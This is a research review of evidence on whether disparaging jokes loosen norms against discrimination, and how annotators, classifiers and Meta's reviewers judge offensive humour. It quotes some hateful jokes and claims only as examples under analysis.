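In 2013, Thomae and Viki applied the theory to rape proclivity, which is men's stated willingness to commit rape in hypothetical situations. They reported that sexist jokes increased it among men high in hostile sexism. In the experiment that researchers later tried to replicate, 107 men read either four sexist jokes and one neutral joke or one sexist joke and four neutral ones. They then read five date-rape scenarios and reported whether they would have behaved like the man in each.

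Studies from 2007, 2010 and 2017 also linked sexist jokes to rape proclivity, but under different conditions. In one, the effect depended on the victim being an acquaintance. In another, it depended on the reader not disliking the jokes. In the third, it was stronger when a woman told the jokes. These conditions could all be real, but chance becomes a more plausible explanation when each study finds an effect under a different condition.

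In *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, McLatchie and Thomae (2023) repeated Thomae's earlier experiment with 268 men and again with 262, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. The original experiment had found that the jokes raised rape proclivity more in men who scored higher on hostile sexism, with an interaction of 0.09. The replications found interactions in the opposite direction, of −0.12 and −0.04. The Bayes factor for all three experiments together was 0.04, which means the data were about 25 times more probable if there was no interaction than under the positive effect that the researchers had modelled.

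McLatchie and Thomae's replications included no attention checks, and some participants wrote irrelevant text when invited to write a joke, although excluding these participants made little difference. Participants also thought the control jokes were fairly sexist. In the second replication, the average sexism rating was 3.8 out of 7 for the sexist set and 3.1 for the control set. This small difference would make any effect of the sexist jokes harder to detect.

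Prejudiced norm theory could still be right despite this failure to replicate. Ford and his colleagues had already suggested that jokes may loosen norms only slightly, enough to excuse a patronising remark but nothing worse. However, the first replication used sexist jokes from Ford's own experiments, and researchers had cited the original finding as support for the theory, so that replication's failure should lower confidence in the theory somewhat.

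### How strong the evidence is

Some other tests have also found no effect. Richardson, a student of Ford's, measured whether participants went along with women's wrong answers in a line-length task. Neither sexist humor nor hostile sexism affected how much they conformed. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people a clip of just over a minute from the comedian Anthony Jeselnik. Half saw sexist jokes, and half saw jokes that were about equally offensive but not sexist. The sexist clip did not increase benevolent sexism.

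Weber and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence for or against the theory. That seems fair, since they did not separate participants by their existing hostility toward women, and the theory concerns tolerance of discrimination more than agreement with flattering stereotypes. They did find another possible harm. Women were less interested than men in leading a task after the sexist clip, but not after the other clip. The effect was small, and the difference between women who saw the sexist clip and women who saw the other one just missed statistical significance.

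The successful experiments may overestimate the effect. In the newspaper experiment and the three American experiments on other target groups, the key results only just reached significance. Even if the true effects were as large as the estimates, each experiment would have had roughly a 50% to 66% chance of a significant result, and all four would reach significance about one time in eight. This is a reason to expect smaller effects in larger samples, though it doesn't prove selective reporting. Ford took part in all the main experiments on tolerance described here, so independent replications would be especially valuable.

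Most of the outcomes were imagined, such as how ashamed a man would feel or how he would treat prisoners. In the newspaper experiment, the men answered the survey as part of the imagined scene, so some may have reported what they thought people in that office would approve of instead of what they believed. The budget cuts are the closest to actual discrimination, because the students thought their advice might affect the decision.

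The experiments also measured responses soon after the jokes, which suits a theory about norms in the immediate setting but doesn't show whether people are any more tolerant the next day. In a student study, Vashist found no effect of immediate exposure to sexist humor, but people with greater cumulative exposure were more sexist. Repeated exposure might have made them more sexist, or sexist people might seek out more sexist humor.

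Disparaging jokes plausibly make prejudiced people briefly more tolerant of mild discrimination. The evidence that jokes do this more than equivalent serious statements is weaker, because it comes from a few mostly small experiments in which the jokes and the serious statements differed in more than humor.

### Scoring one joke for an average reader

An evaluator who scores a joke by its effect on an average reader could give it a score near zero even if it makes some readers more willing to discriminate. In the prison and budget experiments, the jokes had no significant effect on participants as a whole, but they strengthened the relationship between prejudice and harsh treatment. If the average stayed the same, the least prejudiced participants must have treated the target group better after the jokes, perhaps because the jokes annoyed them. Their better treatment would offset the harsher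 treatment by others in the average, but it would not protect a Muslim employee whose manager is one of the prejudiced readers.

An evaluator could instead score a joke for the readers it is most likely to affect. If prejudice followed a normal curve, about 16% of readers would be at least one standard deviation more prejudiced than average. The share would be much higher on a forum where hostility to the group the joke disparages is common, but an evaluator who sees only the text cannot know who will read it.

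Ford and Ferguson suspect that only relatively mild jokes loosen norms against discrimination, because even prejudiced people may not accept extreme ones in a playful spirit. They infer this from older research on what people find funny, so it is only a hypothesis. If they are right, ranking jokes by severity may not help identify the ones that loosen norms most, because those jokes will tend to get the lowest scores for offensiveness.

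Scoring one text at a time also matches the experiments poorly, because they typically exposed people to several jokes. Participants in the newspaper experiment read four sexist jokes that colleagues were swapping, so it did not measure the effect of a single joke. Ford and Ferguson expect that laughter from others would strengthen the effect and visible disapproval would weaken it. A thread of ten mild jokes that everyone applauds might therefore change the perceived norm more than one would expect from the jokes' individual scores. A platform could address this by scoring whole threads, including the replies.

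Raters' own reactions are not a good guide either, because guidelines that make raters concentrate on a joke's message, as Ford's instructions did, put them in a different state of mind from someone reading it for fun.

The evidence is too weak to justify a developer telling raters to score a joke higher than the equivalent statement. It gives developers a better reason not to lower the score on the grounds that nobody takes jokes seriously, because in these experiments the jokes seemed to increase tolerance of discrimination specifically when prejudiced people did not take them seriously.

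## How annotators scored offensive jokes

Laboratory studies of how people judge jokes and statements use only a handful of remarks, while datasets contain labels for hundreds or thousands of jokes. None of the datasets discussed here pairs jokes with equivalent statements, but they give some idea of which offensive jokes raters accept and which raters are most likely to accept them.

### HaHackathon: humor and offense as separate questions

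*SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes HaHackathon, a competition in which teams trained models to predict how funny and how offensive people would find a text. The dataset has 10,000 English texts, of which 8,000 are tweets and 2,000 come from a collection of short jokes. To make sure that some texts would offend, the organizers searched the collection for words linked to common targets of hate speech. They selected 1,000 jokes that made fun of a targeted group and 1,000 that only mentioned one. In one joke that makes fun of its target, a fat server at McDonald's apologizes for the wait, and the customer pretends to have heard "weight".

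Twenty Americans rated each text, five from each of four age bands between 18 and 70. They said whether the writer intended the text to be humorous, whether it was generally offensive, and whether it offended them personally or on someone else's behalf. After each "yes" they gave a rating from 1 to 5. "Generally offensive" meant that the text targeted people simply for belonging to a group, or that many people would probably take offense. A "yes" to that question could therefore mean that the rater saw an attack or that they predicted a reaction, two judgments that Cercas Curry and colleagues would separate.

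Funnier texts got slightly lower offense ratings, as would be expected if amusement makes raters lenient. The correlation across the humorous texts was −0.16. In the joke collection it was −0.42, so funniness accounted for about 18% of the variation in offense. Among tweets it was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Meaney and colleagues suggest that the relationship may be subtler in naturally occurring text. A simpler explanation is that more than 60% of the tweets had an average offense rating of 0.1 or less, on a scale up to 5, so their ratings had little room to fall.

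Even the stronger correlation does not show that finding a joke funny makes annotators rate it as less offensive. As with Bill and Naus's correlation, the effect could run in either direction, and crude jokes may be both less funny and more offensive.

A later analysis of the same ratings makes the amusement explanation look weaker. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, found that men gave lower offense ratings than women, and younger raters gave lower ones than older raters. The link between funniness and offense was weakest among these lenient raters, when it should have been strongest if they were lenient because the jokes amused them. For men, funniness had almost no relationship with general offense and a negative one only with personal offense. Low ratings leave less room for a correlation, so this isn't decisive, but it suggests that men and younger people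 had some other reason for their lower scores.

The gender gap in general offense was small. Men's average rating for a text was higher than women's in 47% of comparisons, close to an even split. The figure for personal offense was 41%. Some individual jokes showed much larger gaps. In one, the speaker helps "blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women gave it an average of 2.2 for general offense, while men gave it 0.17. Men rated a pun about a Jewish pirate whose wife has died as more offensive than women did, at 2.1 compared with 1.0. Each text had only about ten ratings from each sex, so some of the largest gaps must be due to chance.

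HaHackathon can't show whether raters underrate the offensiveness of jokes, because it has no plain insults for comparison. The organizers took their non-humorous tweets from celebrities, trivia accounts, film quotations and organizations that support the targets of hate speech. It is also unclear who answered the offense questions. According to the 2021 paper, raters scored offense whether or not they had called the text humorous, but the 2022 article reports that raters who saw no humorous intent got no further questions. If the article is right, a rater who took a supposed joke for plain abuse could not report the offense.

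One of the quality checks may have made the pool of raters more lenient. The organizers discarded a rater's batch if the rater identified fewer than 60% of the items from the joke collection as intended humor, and they replaced 301 of 2,364 batches for this reason. Half of the jokes in that collection made fun of a group, so a rater who refused to call any such joke humorous would have identified only about half of the items and failed the check. That rater would have been ignoring the instructions, which asked about genre and not funniness, but would also have been unusually unwilling to treat an insult as a joke. Nobody knows how many of the 301 batches came from such raters. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) uses jokes from the dataset to test language models.

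### HUHU: prejudiced tweets with and without jokes

HUHU, a Spanish competition dataset, contains plain insults. *Challenges in Humor Recognition* (Labadie Tamayo, 2023) describes its 3,449 tweets, which are all prejudiced against women and feminists, LGBTI people, immigrants and racial minorities, or overweight people. Of these, 1,125 are humorous. One riddle likens women to clouds because the day turns lovely when they leave. Five students scored the prejudice in each tweet from 1 ("a little") to 5 ("a lot").

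The humorous tweets tended to get higher scores than the plain ones. Labadie Tamayo takes this as evidence that humor can make a prejudiced message more hurtful. Woodzicka and colleagues found the opposite for sexist jokes and statements. This result also fits poorly with the competition's overview, *Everybody Hurts, Sometimes* (Labadie Tamayo, Chulvi-Ferriols and Rosso, 2023), whose abstract starts from the premise that humor usually evades moral judgement.

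Both could be true because of how the organizers selected tweets. Before anyone scored the tweets, three other raters judged whether each one was prejudiced, and the organizers kept only those that at least two raters called prejudiced. This excluded any joke whose prejudice two or more raters missed.

Suppose, for example, that jokes and plain tweets are equally prejudiced overall, with severity following a normal curve. The first raters admit plain tweets of above-average severity, but they are more lenient with jokes and admit only those at least half a standard deviation above average. They then pass over 38% of the jokes that they would have admitted as plain tweets. The admitted jokes average 1.14 standard deviations above the mean, against 0.80 for the admitted plain tweets. If the second group of raters judges severity accurately, they will score the jokes about a third of a standard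 deviation higher than the plain tweets, although the procedure as a whole has underrated the jokes.

This reversal happens only if the second raters are less lenient toward jokes than the first. If they had made the same allowance, the jokes in the example would still have scored lower, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their guidelines give some reason to think they were stricter. The raters were told that every tweet contained prejudice, and that mocking a group was one of the two main ways to express it, so they had little reason to dismiss a tweet because it was a joke.

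Humorous tweets were scarce, so the organizers added 1,402 jokes from an older Spanish collection whose annotators had already tagged them with relevant targets, such as women or an ethnic group. Only about 500 of these jokes got through the selection step into the final dataset. Some of the others were probably harmless, and some may have been duplicates, so the share removed, nearly two thirds, doesn't measure how often the first raters missed harmful jokes. They could still have judged many harmful jokes to be harmless.

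The jokes and the plain tweets also differ in content. The older collection supplied 518 of the 1,125 jokes, or 46%, but only one of the plain tweets. About 19% of its items targeted overweight people, compared with 6% of the tweets the organizers gathered themselves, and 13% targeted LGBTI people, compared with 27%. A joke polished for retelling may also be more pointed than a passing complaint on Twitter.

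The division into humorous and non-humorous tweets is also uncertain, because it too came from a vote of three raters. In one tweet they labelled non-humorous, the writer promises to stop saying "feminazi" because "feminist" is insulting enough. Many readers would call that a joke. If sarcastic tweets were often labelled non-humorous, the comparison is partly between obvious jokes and subtle ones.

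### Seventy-six raters and 210 sexist jokes

HUHU's raters agreed least about prejudice against women. In *Social or Individual Disagreement?*, Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues (2023) investigated this by giving 210 sexist jokes from the dataset to 76 first-year psychology students in Spain, about three quarters of them women. In one fairly mild joke, Socrates is a woman who knows only that she doesn't know what to wear. Other jokes justify violence. Every student labelled each of the 210 jokes as sexist or not and as humorous or not, and rated how offensive it was.

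The students chose "sexist" for 81% of the labels. HUHU's raters and the researchers had both already judged the jokes to be prejudiced, so the other 19% were misses by that standard. The set had no plain statements to compare the jokes with. It also had no harmless jokes, so a student who labeled everything sexist would have had a perfect score.

The students also answered six questions about hostile neosexism, which is hostility to women centred on the belief that feminism has gone too far and now puts men at a disadvantage. One item was that women are easily offended. Students who scored higher were less inclined to call the jokes sexist, but the correlation was only 0.23. That accounts for about 5% of the differences between students, and with 76 people the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about 0.01 to 0.44.

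Chulvi and colleagues divided the students into four groups, according to whether they were above or below average in hostile neosexism and in their readiness to call the jokes sexist. They measured agreement within each group with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and works well when one label is much more common than the other. The correction depends on how often a group uses each label, so readers can calculate each group's share of "sexist" labels from the published figures.

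| Hostile neosexism | Readiness to say "sexist" | Students | Share of "sexist" labels | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 26 | 91% | 0.84 |
| Low | Low | 17 | 68% | 0.38 |
| High | High | 12 | 91% | 0.83 |
| High | Low | 21 | 76% | 0.49 |

The group that gave the lowest offensiveness ratings was low in hostile neosexism. Of its 17 members, 14 placed themselves on the left or moderate left and none on the right. They were more inclined than other students to see humor in the jokes. Chulvi and colleagues suspect that they assume humor does not hurt, which resembles the attitude that Ford calls cavalier humor belief. That assumption could explain their low ratings or result from them. A developer who screened out raters with hostile views of women would have kept these 17.

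Students' ideology was more clearly related to their attitudes than to their labels. Students on the right scored higher in hostile neosexism. But when the groups are added up, 9 of the 16 students on the right were less ready than average to call the jokes sexist, compared with 9 of 15 in the centre, 9 of 17 on the moderate left and 11 of 28 on the left. The figure was 12 of 18 for men and 26 of 58 for women. With so few people, none of these differences is reliable. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), which describes a sexism detector, likewise found that grouping raters by their labelling habits worked better than grouping them by demographics.

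Chulvi and colleagues also studied how many raters a joke needs. They drew random panels of 3 to 45 students, 10,000 for each size, and calculated the agreement within each panel. In small panels, agreement varied a lot between draws. The variation shrank quickly up to about 12 raters and slowly after that. The researchers conclude that disagreement is social rather than individual. In their view, people hold one of a limited number of positions, so beyond a certain point new raters add no new disagreement.

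The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. The agreement between two randomly chosen students does not depend on the size of the panel, so average agreement would have stayed roughly level even if each of the 76 students had entirely personal reasons for their labels. The variation shrinks because larger samples give more precise estimates. Twelve is better understood as the point where extra raters add little precision about this group of students.

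A second simulation, more useful for planning a dataset, estimated how large a panel must be to reflect the mix of the four groups. It usually took 10 to 12 people. The smallest group makes up 16% of the students, so a random panel of three would include none of its members about 60% of the time, compared with about 13% for a panel of 12. Panels might need to be larger for a population more varied than psychology students at one university.

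### What a majority vote does to a disputed joke

Most datasets give each text one label, usually chosen by majority vote, so the label doesn't show whether a minority objected. Sharshar and colleagues chose the labels in their benchmark by majority vote among seven raters, four men and three women. If all three women found a joke harmful and all four men found it safe, it would be labeled safe, and a model that flagged it would be marked wrong.

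If 40% of potential raters would call a joke harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will label it harmful 35% of the time. The figure falls to 32% with five raters and 15% with 25. Adding raters makes the label more likely to match what most people think, and so more likely to leave out the minority's view.

Sometimes a majority vote should override a minority rating. In HaHackathon, a few men rated tweets as both humorous and offensive even though the tweets came from accounts that support the targets of hate speech, and a majority vote corrects mistakes like that. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless jokes, a majority of three will wrongly flag under 1%. Counting a joke as harmful when any one of the three raters objects would catch the disputed joke 78% of the time, but would also wrongly flag 14% of harmless jokes. In signal detection terms, changing the voting rule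 mostly moves the threshold for calling a joke harmful.

An average reflects the minority's scores, but it doesn't distinguish a severe harm that few raters see from a mild one that they all see. HUHU's scoring formula appears to count a rater who sees no prejudice against a group as zero. A joke that one rater scores 5 and four others consider harmless then averages 1, the same as a joke that all five score 1.

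In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. The raters disagreed on 34% of the comments. On 16%, only one rater saw sexism, so the majority label was "not sexist". Each trio consisted of two men and a woman, so any comment that only the woman considered sexist received that label. The dataset may include few jokes, so these figures only show how much disagreement a majority vote can hide in general.

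Ordinary quality checks would not have revealed a lenient rater in this study. All nine raters correctly labelled at least 95% of a set of clear test comments. But when the three Moroccan raters each labelled another, shared set of comments, the share they called sexist ranged from 33% to 55%. Clear cases can show whether raters understand the definition, but not where they draw the line on a borderline joke.

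### From labels to classifiers

A classifier can turn a tendency in its training labels into a fixed rule. During training, a standard classifier gives each text a probability p of being harmful and receives a penalty that grows as p departs from the label. If a share q of similar texts carry the label "harmful", the average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. For jokes of the kind that 40% of raters would call harmful, three-rater votes produce the label 35% of the time, so the classifier learns to give such jokes a probability of about 0.35. Developers commonly flag texts above 0.5, in which case the classifier passes all of them. If the minority was right about these jokes, the miss rate has risen from 65% in the labels to 100% in the classifier's decisions. The same rule would flag every joke of a kind that 60% of raters consider harmful.

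Bazaid and Zubiaga found something like this pattern in classifiers trained on their majority labels. The classifiers missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three raters had called sexist, and 31% to 56% of those that only two had. The missed comments included sarcastic remarks and indirect statements about women's proper role. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra, used as a grader with the raters' own definition of sexism, erred in the other direction. It flagged more than half of the comments that only one rater had called sexist, which counted as false alarms. Its other false alarms included religious advice about modesty that all three raters had considered harmless.

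Classifiers trained on jokes sometimes overestimate offense. The best HaHackathon models often predicted high offense for ironic jokes that raters considered harmless, such as a riddle that asks why black people eat fried chicken and answers that it tastes good. The models had probably learned that such openings usually lead to an insult. In HUHU, the model that best predicted prejudice scores gave tweets about a single group scores that were too low, but by about as much for jokes as for plain tweets. That comparison assumes the raters' scores are correct.

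Training a classifier on the share of raters who chose each label preserves more information than training it on the majority label. A text that one rater in three called sexist has a target of one third instead of zero, and a developer can send texts with middling scores to a human reviewer. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers this way, the predictions usually moved closer to the raters' votes on disputed comments and further from them on unanimous ones. The classifiers still could not reliably identify which comments people would dispute, so a reviewer who saw only texts with middling scores would miss many disputed comments.

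## Cartoons and memes that Meta's reviewers judged

Meta's reviewers decide whether real posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, unlike annotators, whose labels go into a dataset. Meta keeps nearly all of these decisions private, but the Oversight Board publishes a review history for each case it takes up in full. The history usually includes how many users reported the post, whether people or software handled the reports, and the outcome.

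### Forty decisions on the Knin cartoon

In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper*. As the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) describes it, rats take over the Croatian city of Knin because they want to live in a "pure rat country". A piper from the village of Čavoglave lures them into a tractor, and they disappear forever. Everyone then lives happily ever after.

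The film never mentions Serbs, but its audience understood the references. Knin was the capital of a self-declared Serb state during Croatia's war of independence. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995, and some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is the birthplace of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb war song.

The post drew over 380,000 views and 397 reports, 362 of them for hate speech. Croatian-speaking reviewers made about 40 decisions on it, most on appeal, and found no violation each time. No reviewer escalated it to Meta's specialized teams, which can consider intent and context. After a certain number of decisions, an automated system began rejecting new reports so that reviewers would not have to review the same post again. The Oversight Board suspects that this system also made it harder for reviewers to notice that the post was "trending", which would have been a reason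 to escalate it.

Meta stood by its decision when the Board shortlisted the case. In late January 2022, when the Board chose the case for full review, Meta's policy team decided that the cartoon violated the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter, and removed it. While drafting an explanation for the Board, Meta then concluded that the cartoon had violated the letter of the policy and that every earlier review had been wrong.

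If the 40 decisions were independent, a reviewer's chance of catching this cartoon was probably below 7%, since a higher chance would rarely produce 40 misses in a row. That suggests a shared cause rather than 40 lapses of attention. According to the Board, reviewers thought the policy required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta's policy team also assumed at first that the letter of the policy did not cover groups identified only by implication, which supports the Board's explanation. Meta tells ordinary reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, so a reviewer who read it as the policy team did could only leave the cartoon up or escalate it.

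If the Board is right, the same reviewers would have allowed an equally indirect serious post and removed a joke that called Serbs rats outright. Humor might still matter indirectly, because a fable lets people make a comparison without stating it. Reviewers could then miss a larger share of harmful jokes than of harmful plain statements, even if they found none of the jokes funny. Adding reviewers would not help, since they would all read the rule the same way.

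The fairy-tale form may have more directly influenced how severe Meta thought the post was. Even after accepting that the cartoon was hate speech, Meta argued that it was not a violent threat because it showed expulsion without violence. The Board answered that the tractor refers to a real, forcible removal, and that a metaphor can convey a threat as effectively as a direct statement. A serious post celebrating the 1995 operation by name would probably have been harder to describe as nonviolent.

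The Board recommended telling reviewers that the policy covers implicit references when people would reasonably understand them. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon* (2022), the company agreed only in part. It would remove implicit hate if somebody escalated it and Meta could reasonably understand the user's intent. One example it gives is a meme that places a picture of Hitler with German children beside one of Angela Merkel with Syrian refugees, captioned "Germany then vs. Germany now". Meta considers the intent ambiguous and leaves such posts up. The company is deliberately lenient toward implicit content, whether or not it is funny. Its approach also relies on escalation, the step that failed in the Knin case.

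### A cartoon character denies the Holocaust

The hateful claims in the next case were explicit, so implicitness cannot explain why the post stayed up. In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a meme of Squidward, a character from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*, presenting "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The false "facts" included claims that the Nazis could not have murdered six million Jews and that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. According to the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024), the post stayed up after six user reports.

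That number overstates how often anyone misjudged the meme, because software handled four of the reports, either assessing the post as harmless or closing the report without review. Meta began closing lower-risk reports automatically early in the COVID-19 pandemic because it had fewer reviewers. It was still doing this in May 2023, when it also closed a user's appeal.

Only two people reviewed the post, which used a cartoon character to deny the Holocaust. The first reviewed it on October 7, 2020, five days before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Meta says its earlier rules allowed the post. The Oversight Board disagrees, because those rules already banned mocking the victims of hate crimes, and it considers Holocaust denial inherently mocking when a cartoon character delivers it. If the Board is right, the comic format was a reason to judge the post more harshly than the same claims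 in plain prose.

The second reviewer left the meme up in May 2023, when the rules clearly prohibited it. Meta does not require reviewers to record why they leave a post up, so this reviewer may have thought it was a harmless joke, but may equally have been in a hurry or not have known the rule. The reviewers' reasons in the Knin case are also unknown. Some may have excused the film as satire, since it came from a website that had already featured in Croatian debates about satire and free speech. The Board's explanation fits the evidence better, but it is an inference from the pattern of decisions and from what Meta said afterwards.

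After Meta removed the Squidward meme, the user who posted it claimed to be a comedian parodying the beliefs of the far right. The Board found no sign of parody in the post, which lacked the exaggeration typical of satire and simply repeated what Holocaust deniers say. Its hashtags seemed designed to attract more viewers. When others criticised the post in the comments, the user insisted that it was "real history". That reply is probably the best evidence against the parody defence, and an evaluator who saw only the image would have missed it.

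Research commissioned by the Board found that people often use children's cartoon characters in memes to get past moderation and reach younger audiences. This suggests that some users expect the format to help them evade moderation, but it does not establish that the format works.

### Satire that Meta removed

The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* (2021) describes a meme in which a sweating cartoon figure with a Turkish flag for a face is choosing between buttons labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Two reviewers agreed that the meme broke Facebook's rules, but the first chose the hate speech policy and the second chose a policy against cruelty to victims. Facebook removed the meme under the cruelty policy, then decided on appeal that the hate speech policy was the right basis.

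Facebook objected only to the button that called Armenians terrorists, which it considered an attack on an ethnic group. The other button denied the Armenian genocide, but Facebook's rule against genocide denial covered only the Holocaust. Facebook also argued that the sweating figure could be endorsing the statements rather than condemning them.

A majority of the Board judged the removal wrongful because they thought Facebook should have considered the buttons together. People use this meme to expose contradictions, and the majority read it as mocking the Turkish government for denying a genocide while justifying it. A minority thought the user's intent was unclear. They accepted that satire is often ambiguous but argued that its target should be clear.

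Facebook had once exempted humor from its hate speech policy but dropped the exemption after a civil rights audit in 2020. It told the Board that defining what people find funny was not workable for moderation at scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire but left it out of the public rules. Someone judging the meme by the public rules could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who knew of the exception.

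The Elon Musk post, which Meta removed and later restored, also contains openly hateful sentences. It shows an invented thread on X in which a user writes, among other things, "KKK never did anything wrong to black people", and Musk replies, "Looking into this...." The satire depends on the statements being outrageous, because the point is that Musk takes them seriously. The Oversight Board does not say whether a person or software removed the post, so the removal may not have been a human reviewer's error.

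Meta has made similar mistakes with political satire that attacks no social group. In 2023, according to the Oversight Board, it removed a Dutch cartoonist's drawing of Taliban men lowering a car crusher onto a group of women. It also removed an image that mocked Kamala Harris and Tim Walz as the pair from the film *Dumb and Dumber*, a case covered in the Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024). Meta blamed human error for that removal, according to The Star's *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024), while the Board saw a tendency to enforce the rules too strictly against satire and political speech.

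Automation protected the Knin cartoon from further review, but it can also repeat a wrongful removal many times. Robertson, in *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook's automated image takedowns are broken*, describes a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's image-matching software kept removing. Of 215 appeals against the removals, 98% succeeded, though they all concerned this one image.

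Reliance on explicit wording would explain the Knin decisions and the removals of the two-buttons meme and the Musk post. The Knin cartoon endorses comparing Serbs to rats but contains no openly hateful sentence about them. The other two posts quote hateful sentences to condemn them. An evaluator that reacted only to the words would get all three wrong because it could not tell endorsing hate from condemning it. Making it stricter about hateful wording would remove more satire without catching the Knin cartoon. Reliance on wording does not explain the decisions on the Squidward meme, because two reviewers passed it even though its denial was explicit.

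### What the satire exception covers

The satire exception, now part of Meta's public Hateful Conduct policy, requires a post to mock its hateful elements or whoever it attributes them to. The Musk post qualifies because it attributes the slogans to extremists and mocks Musk's response to them. The two-buttons meme also qualifies on the majority's reading. The Knin cartoon does not qualify because it ridicules Serbs rather than the people who call them rats.

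Being funny is therefore not enough to qualify for Meta's exception, and a reviewer who passes an insult to women because it is only a joke is not applying it. The exception also applies only to jokes that violate some other rule, and those rules change. An earlier version of the policy banned comparing women to household objects, but the current list of banned comparisons omits this. If a reviewer now passes a joke that makes this comparison, the reason may be unrelated to humor.

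The exception is among the rules that require additional context to enforce, and ordinary reviewers may not have that context. In its *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2021), Meta promised its regional and escalation teams a framework for judging satire but said it could not immediately extend this to ordinary moderators. More escalations could slow reviews and take time from more severe cases. Meta had consulted academics, comedians, satirical publications and others, who advised that the target of a joke often indicates its intent and that true satire does not "punch down". A reviewer could use this test to distinguish the Knin cartoon from the two-buttons meme only after working out whom each one attacked.

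The Board had also recommended giving moderators access to local experts and time to consult them. Meta later reported that it had done what the Board asked, but the Board noted in the Musk case that Meta had published nothing that would let anyone verify this.

When a post's purpose is unclear, Meta may remove it if it quotes hateful speech but leaves it up if the possible hate is only implicit. Meta may therefore remove satire that quotes an insult while leaving up a hostile joke that only hints at one.

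### Mockery in decisions from 2025 and 2026

Some recent Board decisions also involve ridicule. In one case, Meta at first left up a comment mocking a person for using a wheelchair. Another involved an AI-altered interview with a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better health education. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the fake version shows her giving healthy-eating advice while eating junk food. Meta left it up because it contained no statement of inferiority about her appearance, and because the rule on manipulated images did not cover misrepresenting what someone had done. The Board ordered its removal in September 2026, calling it bullying and part of a viral series, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. As in the Knin case, Meta's rule focused on what a post states, although the ridicule came from what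 the video showed.

In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), members of the Oversight Board disagreed about whom a fake video attacked. The video shows a Scottish councillor saying that refugees are welcome even if they rape women, because white people do that too. A majority found that it accused refugees as a group of a serious crime. A minority thought it attacked the councillor's alleged views. The minority's argument resembles the majority's in the two-buttons case, where the meme attributed hateful claims to the Turkish government.

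The Board had invited public comments on how to protect satire and humor in this case, but it did not treat the video as a joke in its summary. The video is also so realistic that viewers could believe the councillor said those words, whereas nobody could mistake the two-buttons meme for an official Turkish statement. No reviewer looked at the users' reports or appeals, but Meta's policy staff judged the video acceptable when the Board raised it. The case is therefore evidence of how policy staff interpret the rules, but not of how ordinary reviewers do.

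### Whether humor caused the misses

A list of missed cartoons does not show that reviewers are more lenient toward cartoons than toward equivalent plain posts, because Meta also misses hateful posts that nobody would call jokes. According to the Oversight Board's list of decisions, in 2025 Meta left up a comment stating that Romani people "should not exist" until the Board intervened. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) concerns a post that Meta initially left up, although its caption openly accused Jewish people of blackmailing politicians. Meta also allowed monkey emojis aimed at Black people in two cases that CyberWell (2026), an organization that monitors online antisemitism, describes as racist abuse. These emojis conveyed the abuse implicitly but did not rely on humor.

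Some harmful jokes stay up because nobody reviews them in time, so they aren't evidence of how people judge humor. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) describes a Facebook post, with laughing emojis, that jokes that a husband beat his wife over a spelling mistake in a letter and that she deserved it. A user reported it three times in February 2023, but no reviewer looked at it within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed the report automatically, as it would have done for a serious post.

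The Board's cases cannot be used to estimate a miss rate either. A user has to appeal, and the Board then selects a small number of cases, often because they raise a wider problem. Its summary decisions cover only cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake, so all of them contain an error. Cases can also drop out, as when a user deleted an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar before the Board could rule on it in 2026. The decisions show that reviewers sometimes pass harmful cartoons and that Meta sometimes removes satire, but not how often either happens or which is more common.

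Meta could find out whether its reviewers miss hateful jokes more often than plain hateful posts by having experts recheck a random sample of posts and record which ones are jokes. If reviewers miss 20% of hateful plain posts and 30% of hateful jokes, the sample would need about 300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To isolate the effect of humor, the experts would also have to record how explicit each post was. Meta's existing records aren't detailed enough for this. In the Squidward case, Meta could not tell the Oversight Board how accurately it removed Holocaust denial, partly because its reviewers label such posts only as "hate speech". In 2026 the Board was still urging Meta to implement a recommendation that would allow comparisons of accuracy across languages and regions.

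## Tests of hate speech detectors on sarcasm and jokes

Automated detectors are easier to study than Meta's reviewers because researchers can choose the texts and count every error. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a widely used test of these detectors, leaves out humor. It has 3,728 short English texts, sorted into 29 functional tests that each check one ability. Eighteen use hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other eleven use harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it.

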